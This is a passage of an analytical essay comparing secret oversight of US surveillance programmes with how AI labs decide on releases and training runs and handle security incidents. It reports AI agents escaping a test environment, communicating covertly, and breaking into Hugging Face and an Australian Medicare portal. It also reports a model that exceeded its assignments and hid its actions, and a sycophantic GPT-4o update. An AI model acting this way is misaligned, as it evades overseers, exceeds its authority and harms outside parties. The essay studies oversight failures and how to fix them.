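The inquiry also raised doubts about the programme's value. One FBI study of a sample of leads found that 1.2% had contributed significantly, for example by identifying a terrorist. FBI officials still thought the leads worth following, and Hayden called the programme extremely valuable. Secrecy had made it less useful, because the CIA gave access to many senior managers but too few of the analysts who could have used the reports. The public received a 38-page summary in 2009. The longer report remained fully classified until 2015,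 when *The New York Times* obtained a partial version by suing (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2019).

Inspectors general depend on the president to keep their jobs. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and reasons that the law requires. Horowitz was not among those dismissed. In September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. Inspectors general who still have the right to open every file may now hesitate to publish what they find.

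### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after 2001 to weigh counterterrorism programmes against civil liberties, and made it an independent agency in 2007. Its five members can see classified material and publish what they can without compromising security. No more than three may belong to the same party. The board had no full-time chair until May 2013, a few days before the first articles based on Snowden's documents appeared.

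In January 2014 the board reported on the bulk collection of phone records, which the surveillance court had been approving for more than seven years. A majority of the board concluded that the law did not authorise the programme, and the board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The board examined the classified evidence without revealing secrets, but it started only after a leak, when members of Congress and the president asked it to.

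Trump removed the board's three Democratic members in January 2025. This left one Republican and no quorum, so the board could not open or close projects, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. Two of the three sued, and Judge Walton, who had rebuked the NSA in 2009, ruled in May that the removals were unlawful. He warned that members whom a president could dismiss at will would be "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee, Newsday reported. The White House replied that the Constitution allows the president to remove people who exercise his executive authority.

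The statute does not expressly restrict the president's power to remove members, and the appeal centered on that gap. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended Walton's ruling in July. Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported that the court later put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a dispute over the Federal Trade Commission.

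On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). The majority overruled whatever remained of a 91-year-old precedent protecting the heads of independent agencies, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The removed members of the privacy board now have a much weaker case. A company designing its own oversight should write down who may dismiss a reviewer, and on what grounds, before any dispute begins.

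### Corrections made in secret and after leaks

| Overseer | Did it keep the secret? | Main error it caught | How late | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Justice Department lawyer | Yes | None | – | A second reader |
| His successors | Yes | Flawed legal basis, and activities it did not cover | About two and a half years after the programme began | Early access |
| A few congressional leaders | No known leak | None | – | Staff, counsel, the department's side of the dispute |
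| Surveillance court | No known leak | NSA breaches of its rules in 2009 and 2011 | About three years in each case | Investigators, and until 2015 regular opposing argument |
| NSA inspector general | No known leak | Mistakes in carrying out orders | First had access after ten months | The legal opinion |
| Justice Department inspector general | No known leak | Errors in the Page applications | About three years after the first | A role before the court ruled |
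| Privacy board | No known leak | Phone-records programme without legal authority or clear benefit | More than seven years after the court approved it | A full-time chair before 2013, secure tenure |

There is no evidence that any of these overseers leaked, although *The New York Times* had several anonymous sources in 2005. One of them, Thomas Tamm, later identified himself. He was a lawyer in Baker's office who had never been cleared for the programme, and he became suspicious because certain warrant applications bypassed the usual procedure, an arrangement meant to keep colleagues ignorant of the programme.

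The secret overseers mostly corrected departures from rules that others had already approved. Goldsmith and his colleagues went further and challenged the legal basis itself. Otherwise, the larger questions about bulk collection were effectively answered only after leaks. The government brought its collection of phone records under the court's authority in May 2006 mainly because of press coverage, including an article that officials knew *USA Today* was about to publish. Horowitz also began his review of the Page applications in 2018, after the surveillance had become public.

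The phone-records programme allows the clearest comparison of closed and open review. More than a dozen judges of the surveillance court had approved it over 30 times, but none issued an opinion fully explaining its legal basis until August 2013, two months after Snowden's leak. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the law had never authorised the programme. The American Civil Liberties Union could bring that case because an order Snowden leaked showed that the government was collecting records from the union's phone company. In open court the government had to defend its reading of the law against an opponent, though judges still disagreed and a lower court had upheld the programme.

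The same problem has returned with Section 702. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court renewed the programme for a year in a ruling that, according to a US senator, "found major compliance problems". The Electronic Privacy Information Center sued to obtain the ruling on 24 November, alleging in its complaint that the government should have released it by 13 September (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*).

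The statute expired in June, but the court's approval lets the surveillance continue until March 2027. Some legislators want to use the annual defence bill to renew the statute (Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). The court appears to have caught the problems without any leak, but voters have to weigh the case for renewal without knowing what the judges found.

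## How well have labs decided on releases and training runs behind closed doors?

No court or inspector general regularly examines how AI labs reach their decisions. The public learns about those decisions mainly from former directors and employees, lawsuits, and accounts the companies chose to publish. Most of this information concerns OpenAI, which has had more public disputes than its rivals, so its record may look worse only because more of it is known.

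### Launches that overseers missed, 2022–2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice and learned of the launch on Twitter. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board later, answered in *The Economist* that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. That explains why executives didn't think the launch needed a board decision. But they badly underestimated the launch, which set off a race among the largest technology companies. Directors who rely on executives to flag important launches will miss the ones that executives underestimate.

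The board also learned late that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had skipped a safety review. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and tested it for more than six months before releasing it. During that time, Microsoft tried an early version on Bing users in India without the approval of the two companies' joint safety board. Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Sam Altman, that an independent director heard about the test from an employee in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. The public learned of it in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* about it. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed it.

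A review of Microsoft's chatbot before its wide launch in February 2023 might have been useful, since users in India had already complained that it was rude to them. After the launch, it produced insults and threats until the company limited the length of conversations.

Google's reviewers saw its chatbot Bard before the launch and objected. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that employees testing Bard had called it a "pathological liar", and that one had sent a message, viewed by nearly 7,000 colleagues, urging the company not to launch it. Members of Google's responsible AI team wrote in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready. According to Bloomberg, their manager, Jen Gennai, overruled them. She replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch. Google had kept a similar system from the public for more than a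 year, but changed course after ChatGPT's success.

### The removal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors secretly decided to dismiss Altman. They were Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Sutskever had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and had set it to disappear after they read it. He testified in a lawsuit in October 2025 that he had kept the memo from Altman because Altman would have found a way to make the discussions go away. Much of his evidence came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and he had not checked some of it with the other people involved.

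The directors told almost nobody except their lawyers that they planned to remove Altman. Murati, whom they chose as interim chief executive, heard the night before, and Microsoft heard minutes before the announcement on 17 November. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then threatened to leave, and within five days the board agreed to take Altman back.

A law firm later examined more than 30,000 documents for the new board, but OpenAI published only a summary. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without hearing Altman's side, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

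The directors' secrecy kept Altman from finding out in time to stop them, as they intended. Toner has defended it on those grounds, and his quick return suggests that she was right about his influence. But it also kept the directors from learning how employees and investors would react, which none of the four seems to have foreseen. They could have asked one experienced outsider to test Sutskever's evidence and predict the reaction, with little extra risk of a leak. They also kept their reasons secret after the announcement, when Altman already knew of his dismissal. Employees heard only that he had not been "consistently candid", so they had little reason to side with the board.

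### Testers against the launch date, 2024–2025

OpenAI's safety staff had about a week to test the GPT-4o model before its launch in May 2024. One employee told *The Washington Post* that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners.

OpenAI's post-mortem on a later update to the same model is the best account any lab has published of an overruled objection. On 25 April 2025 the company released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to the post-mortem, the update had done well on the standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). It trusted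 its measurements over the testers' impressions and launched the update. Users posted examples of the flattery within days, and on 28 April the company began to withdraw the update.

The measurements were poor evidence on this question because people tend to like flattery, which may itself have raised the approval scores that OpenAI took as a reason to launch. *The New York Times* later reported that users of the update had also been more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. The testers' vague unease deserved more weight than usual because it was the only evidence that flattery could not have skewed in the update's favour. OpenAI called its decision wrong and promised that behavioural problems could block future launches, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions.

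An objection had more effect at Anthropic the next month. The company disclosed that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, even for internal use. Anthropic released a later version, in which it said it had addressed the problem. Apollo had objected before the model was final, with test results that Anthropic's staff could compare with their own.

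That July, Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight language model in years to allow more safety tests, a week before its planned launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes the research leader Aidan Clark, "This one can't be deprecated". OpenAI used part of the delay to train a copy of the model for misuse in biology and hacking. OpenAI found that the copy still fell short of its threshold for high risk, and released the model in August. The two OpenAI cases that year suggest that the company took more care when it could not reverse a release. That is sensible, but millions of people used the flattering model before OpenAI withdrew it.

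Less is known about the other labs. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation for the model about three weeks later. Even then, outsiders could not tell whether anyone had argued against the launch.

An internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Reuters reported in August 2025 that legal, policy and engineering staff and the company's chief ethicist had approved the rulebook. Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. Court documents from New Mexico, which Reuters reported on in January 2026, indicate that safety staff had warned about romantic chatbots and that Mark Zuckerberg had approved access for minors anyway. Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively.

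At xAI, the chief executive, Elon Musk, seems to have resisted safeguards himself. In the weeks around New Year 2026, people used the company's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and children. CNN reported, citing an unnamed source, that Musk had earlier objected to restrictions on Grok's image generator, and that three members of a small safety staff had recently left. The company limited the feature after several governments intervened.

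### Restricted releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected partners. It wanted defenders to be able to repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei listed the delay in general release among decisions that had been commercially costly and good for safety. Mowshowitz agrees about the cost, but thinks that in several of the cases Amodei listed, other considerations forced the decision in ways the public could not see.

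Withholding Mythos was also Anthropic's choice, since no rule required it. Nathan Calvin, the critic whom Amodei was answering, pointed out that Anthropic had revised its policy to drop its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not adequately show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. The same flexibility left Anthropic free to withhold Mythos or release it. No record of the internal argument is public. According to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, Anthropic later released the model, and by mid-June the White House had shut down the company's flagship models.

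OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-5.6, at the request of two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Altman told staff about this on 24 June, and wrote the next day that officials would approve access "customer by customer", according to The Information, which cited people familiar with the discussions. He presented this as the quickest route to a wide release. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported on 8 July that the general release would follow the next day.

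The request delayed the release by about two weeks. It is unclear whether it improved the decision, because neither side has published what officials examined or whether they found a problem. Approving customers can keep a model from likely misusers, but it does not show how the model behaves when nobody is misusing it. OpenAI built a test of that behaviour in August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in 56% of trials GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the released models, tried to compromise the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that protect the public version, and believes they would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. The result would still have been worth knowing before the release, but OpenAI wrote the test only afterwards.

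### The disputed end of the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) first repeated the newspaper's version, then explained in an update that the two accounts differ less than they seem to. The newspaper and OpenAI agree that separate senior researchers now lead the work on biological risk and on cybersecurity. OpenAI added that these researchers and the leader of work on AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

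Constantin worries that no single team now sees the whole picture. That could create a hidden profile, in which each group considers its own problem tolerable and only Jain could notice that together they are serious. But specialists who sit with the researchers building a model may hear of problems sooner than a separate team would. The public record does not show who proposed the change, whether the team objected, or whether the board's safety committee had a say. Two months later, Jain was explaining why OpenAI had cancelled a model, so the new arrangement did not prevent safety staff from stopping a launch.

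### Pausing the largest training run

Labs disclose far less about training runs than about releases. No frontier lab appears to have published a full account of a decision to start a training run, including the alternatives it considered and the objections it heard. The public learns mainly about pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic have announced some, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not seem to have announced any for safety reasons.

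OpenAI's pause of August 2026 is the most detailed case. On 7 August the company said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, its next model, and that it was stopping internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. It gave the news first to Axios, which published *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, often while using software tools. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

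With the pause, OpenAI corrected an earlier mistake. It already had monitors that could read a model's reasoning and flag dangerous intentions, but had applied them only to the work it considered riskiest. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, admitted the company had not monitored the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in because it had underestimated the system. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or testing. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work, which may be one reason it had not done so earlier. Altman said the slowdown was prompted by a series of cases in which researchers saw models depart from their intended behaviour to varying degrees, rather than by any single event.

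OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. It had said that it wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended, but it did not publish how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it. On 20 September an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that the improvements made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the model involved will not resume training and that OpenAI plans a fresh run. The escape may not have come from the run restarted in August, but it suggests that OpenAI resumed work before it had tested its new protections well enough.

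Days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic insisted its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of November, Anthropic was delaying a training run to improve security. What it knew in August may have justified its earlier confidence, but nobody outside the company could check.

### Why did the objections to GPT-6.1 Astra prevail?

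OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better at working without human help. The company cancelled the launch after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. *The Wall Street Journal*, which interviewed Jain, reported that the model used outside services and went beyond its assignments without asking, and that it tried to hide what it had or had not done (summarised in Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authority and reported its actions truthfully.

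The researchers had stronger evidence than the testers of GPT-4o had in 2025, who could say only that the model felt wrong. The researchers had scores on tests of the behaviour in question and could compare them with the previous model's. OpenAI had also told the public on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was its "most aligned model to date", and had published results on how well the model respected restrictions, so a successor that did worse would have been awkward to explain.

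OpenAI also had less to lose by listening. Its newest flagship was less than four weeks old, so customers already had a strong model. The company had not announced GPT-6.1 Astra, though Gangwar notes it could have done so at its developer conference on 29 September. Releasing a more deceptive model that week would have been reckless even for purely commercial reasons, because training had been paused for a second time and the Senate was investigating the Hugging Face attack.

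These explanations are hard to separate because they all applied at once. A better test of OpenAI's process would be a cancellation made when a rival had just taken the lead and no outsiders were watching. It would also help to know who had argued for the launch, whether the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and whether the directors' safety committee would have used its veto. The public account comes largely from one executive and reflects well on that executive's department.

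A lab can cancel a launch and still keep the model. In *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, a short summary of the *Journal*'s report, Davis (2026) notes that OpenAI will use the same base model for further research. Staff may therefore still work with a version of the model inside the company, where the public cannot see what permissions it has.

### What the public record leaves out

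| Decision | Main source for what happened inside | Delay before the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Launching ChatGPT without telling the board | A former director | 18 months |
| Testing GPT-4 in India without approval | A former employee, then Microsoft | About 18 months |
| Launching Bard despite a critical risk evaluation | Employees | About a month |
| Removing Altman on the basis of a secret memo | Testimony in a lawsuit | About two years |
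| Releasing the flattering GPT-4o | OpenAI | A week |
| Pausing OpenAI's largest planned run | OpenAI | Weeks at most |
| Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's head of safety | Unclear |

Leaks and lawsuits mostly reveal bad decisions, since an employee who watched a careful review has little reason to call a reporter. As an invented example, suppose that labs make 100 decisions, 20 of them bad, and that half of the bad ones leak but only one in twenty of the good ones does. The public would hear of ten bad decisions and four good ones, and would conclude that labs are wrong 71% of the time instead of 20%. The people who make information public also have their own interests. Toner was defending her decision to dismiss Altman, and Sutskever's testimony became public because Musk, who now owns a rival lab, sued OpenAI.

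Companies' own accounts, by contrast, tend to favor the company. A lab can announce that it delayed a model for safety and not mention the models it released over objections. It can also give a flattering reason for a delay that had another cause. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business outlet, reported that when OpenAI announced its August pause, some people online asked whether labs would start using safety as an excuse for disappointing training runs. Outsiders could not tell whether the pause was for safety or because of a disappointing run, and investors were already unhappy with OpenAI's revenue growth. The later findings about Astra's hacking ability make it unlikely that safety was only an excuse. The GPT-4o post-mortem is more credible than most such accounts because it admits a mistake, but OpenAI wrote it after users had exposed the problem.

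The delays in the table also make recent decisions look better than old ones. Most of the damaging facts about OpenAI's conduct in 2022 and 2023 took 18 months or more to come out. The company's decisions in 2026 appear more careful, and some of them probably were, since OpenAI now has better tests and has twice stopped training at real cost. But nearly everything known about those decisions comes from the company or from people describing its announcements. If directors or employees objected and were overruled in the summer of 2026, the public might not learn of it until 2028.

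Comparisons between companies are no more reliable. OpenAI has had a boardroom revolt, a lawsuit from a co-founder and many former employees willing to speak. Google DeepMind has had much less of this, so the lack of comparable stories about its launches since Bard is weak evidence of how well it decides. A fairer comparison would need someone outside each company to read the records it made at the time of every major decision, including the ones that went well.

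## Who was told, and when, in labs' security incidents?

Outsiders can rarely trace an objection to a launch from the person who raised it to the person who decided. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is better documented. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026, gives dates for what its staff noticed and did in response. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation, but they studied how the models behaved, so the account of the human decisions comes from OpenAI itself.

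### Three warnings before the break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. It intended the agents (models that work on their own with software tools) to work separately in a closed environment, but they found ways onto the internet and exchanged information on an improvised message board. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, looking for the test answers, and took login credentials and some private data.

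| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Nothing that reached the leaders of incident response |
| 27 June | An alert led on-call staff to a hacking test, where they found the message board | Advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | Rebuilt the service, told its maker about the flaw and restarted the tests |
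| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before, without naming an attacker | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to evidence that OpenAI's own agents were involved | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | – | Told the public |

The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. They were inside Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, about six weeks after the first warning and two weeks after the second.

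The restart on 7 July looks at least as serious a mistake as the decision of 27 June. OpenAI knew by the time of the restart that agents had taken over one of its own systems. Its responders treated this as a security hole, closed it and ran the same kind of test again. Someone who also knew about the sighting in May would have realised that agents had been finding ways out for six weeks, and might have asked whether they would look for another way out.

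OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face only after it was over. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the FBI had already been notified by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it connected the attack to its own models, and told the public the next day. Shutting down the model took longer. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack, and four days later staff found and shut down one more version from the same family. By then, safety experts were arguing that the models might have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's own policy required a pause in development, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported.

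### Which leaders did not know?

When responders rebuilt the service on 5 and 6 July, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. OpenAI's report does not name them. WIRED reported in August that they included Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, who had written on X that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". WIRED could not find out why the employees who knew had not told Stuckey and the other executives responsible. When asked about this, an OpenAI spokesperson repeated the report's wording on hindsight.

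OpenAI's report gives no date for when Altman, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee first heard of any of the three warnings. The committee later oversaw the company's review of the incident, according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026). If nobody told the committee anything before 19 July, it could not have used its authority over safety during the weeks when the attack was still preventable.

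### Compartmentalization, unclear rules or pressure to ship?

There is no published evidence that anyone held back the May sighting because a colleague lacked clearance. A need-to-know rule could have kept it from the security leaders, since only a few OpenAI staff used the research model that led the attack and the company had practised "information tenting" for at least two years. But the on-call staff of 27 June, whose job was to respond to alerts, found the message board for themselves, and the information still did not reach their leaders.

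The facts were still divided among teams, as in a hidden profile. One team had seen odd behaviour by a model, another had seen suspicious network traffic, and a third was repairing a damaged server. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the chance that the agents will attack an outside company is 1% before any warning, and each warning is five times as likely if they will attack as if they won't. Someone who knows of one warning should then put the chance at about 5%, and someone who knows of all three at about 56%. The true gap would be smaller because the real warnings overlapped, with two concerning the same message board. Such a gap need not come from secrecy rules, since it would also arise among specialists who work on different problems and seldom talk.

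Unclear escalation rules explain more of the record. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published alongside the report, OpenAI admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs of misalignment had contributed to the incident. It also wrote in the report that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. This may be what happened on 27 June. An agent that probes a network during a hacking test can look like a normal part of the test, and a security engineer may not have known that a model's choice of method should be reported. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) supports this reading.

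But unclear rules are also the most comfortable explanation for OpenAI, since a company can fix them by writing better ones. OpenAI already had an incident response plan, and it is not publicly known whether staff misread it, ignored it or found nothing in it that applied. A clearer rule about whom to tell might not have changed the decision of 27 June, because the people on call had looked at the problem and thought it tolerable.

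The evidence of commercial pressure came out a month later. Months before the break-in, two employees had warned top executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to a *New York Times* investigation republished in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The reporters had seen messages between the employees and the executives. The further claim that OpenAI added no security measures rests on the word of anonymous employees, as shown by a passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

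These emails help explain why nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning during the tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate slightly overstates the case that monitoring alone would have been enough, because OpenAI has since tuned its monitors on the behaviour seen in this incident. An older monitor might still have caught something, and the executives had turned down a chance to look into the gap in monitoring.

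The emails offer less evidence about why the warnings of May and June led to no action. No public document connects the on-call decision to a launch date. The tests restarted two days before the planned general release of GPT-5.6, one of the two models involved, which suggests a possible link. But the model that led the attack was never meant for release, and OpenAI has not said who approved the restart or why.

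On this evidence, pressure to ship best explains the missing monitors, and unclear rules best explain the warnings that stopped halfway. Compartmentalization has the weakest support. Settling the matter would require the staff's messages between late May and 7 July, including any in which someone asked whether they were allowed to pass on what they had seen. Those messages may still become public. WIRED reported that attorneys general from 15 states had asked OpenAI to preserve evidence, and that Alabama's had subpoenaed the company.

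### OpenAI's verdict on itself

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a shorter post published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which is an admission of fault. The report's wording is compatible with everyone having acted reasonably.

The company plans to centralise its response to incidents. It will define which behaviours staff must escalate and how severe each is, name the teams that must take part, and settle who may stop a run, who decides whether to tell affected outsiders, and who may approve a restart. Each of these measures would have mattered in June or July. A central team that received every report of an agent leaving its test environment would at least have had the three warnings in one place.

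One of the new rules also requires responders to the most severe alerts to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the test continued because nobody thought they were required to stop it. The Drell panel had proposed a similar shift in the burden of proof for nuclear weapons, under which anyone defending a weapon would have had to prove it safe. But the new rule will help only if the alert counts as severe, and on-call staff did not judge the June alert to be severe.

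OpenAI has not published who will have the power to approve a restart. If that power goes to an executive who is also responsible for a launch date, the people who answered the two employees' emails could face the same choice again, though with a clearer procedure. After the loss of the *Thresher*, the Navy put different officials in charge of exceptions and schedules.

### The forum intrusion of 2023

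OpenAI was more open with its own people about an earlier breach, but less open with outsiders. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

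Executives told the staff at a company-wide meeting that April, and they also told the board. They decided against telling the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Does Not Disclose AI Technology Chatroom Hacking Incident*. *The New York Times*, which broke the story in July 2024, also reported that the executives believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, and that they did not inform the FBI.

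Hundreds of employees therefore knew about the breach for some 15 months before the public did, which is modest evidence that a lab can tell its whole staff about an incident without an immediate leak. The reason for not telling the public was defensible, since customers had no action to take. The decision not to tell the FBI is harder to defend, because the FBI was much better placed than OpenAI's executives to test their theory about who the hacker was, and could have done so in confidence.

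AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The article followed OpenAI's disclosure in October 2026 that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, which could have exposed discussions meant only for executives.

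### Ninety-two days to reach the prime minister's office

On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information. In November a minister released to parliament nearly 100 pages of emails and texts, which can be used to reconstruct who knew what. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out in order.

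| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| No known record of the breach at OpenAI | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI had documented it but not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The responsible agency had an email, but the prime minister's office did not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The longest delay occurred because OpenAI had apparently not looked closely at its agents' past runs. Its security team found the breach when it reviewed billions of them. The on-call staff who let the hacking test continue on 27 June therefore probably did not know that another OpenAI agent had broken into a government website eight days earlier. A rule about sharing information could not have helped them, because nobody in the company seems to have known about the breach.

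OpenAI has to account for the next 29 days, and possibly more, since 12 August is only the latest date by which it had written the incident down. It may have spent some of that time checking what the agent had done, but it notified Hugging Face within a day of finding a far more complicated break-in. That break-in was already public by then, and Hugging Face was investigating and would probably have traced it to OpenAI, whereas the Australian government did not know there was anything to investigate.

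OpenAI then emailed an inbox that the agency, Services Australia, keeps for tip-offs from the public, under the heading "security vulnerability". Staff there saw the email after almost 36 hours and spent several days checking whether the weakness was real. That was a sensible way to handle a tip about a weakness, but slow given that a foreign company's AI had already used it. In Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, though his own government accounted for about a tenth of the delay.

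### What Anthropic and Meta found when they looked

Other labs had similar incidents that they had not noticed. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). WIRED lists Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot among the other developers whose models were involved in similar incidents. Much less is public about how staff at these companies handled the incidents than about how OpenAI's staff did, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone there also dismissed an early warning.

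The order of events is a good argument for disclosure. Anthropic had the records of its tests all along, but it reported the break-ins only after OpenAI, a competitor, had explained what could go wrong. OpenAI gave that warning because Hugging Face had detected an intruder and said so publicly. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had settled the matter privately, Anthropic might have kept running the same kind of test without knowing that its models could get out.

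### What the law requires

Until 2025, a US lab decided for itself whether to report most security incidents. California and New York have since passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to officials. The European Union had already adopted a similar duty in its AI Act of 2024.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
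| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public-records requests; the office publishes anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Broadly follows California's approach |
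| EU AI Act, in force for these models since August 2025 | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

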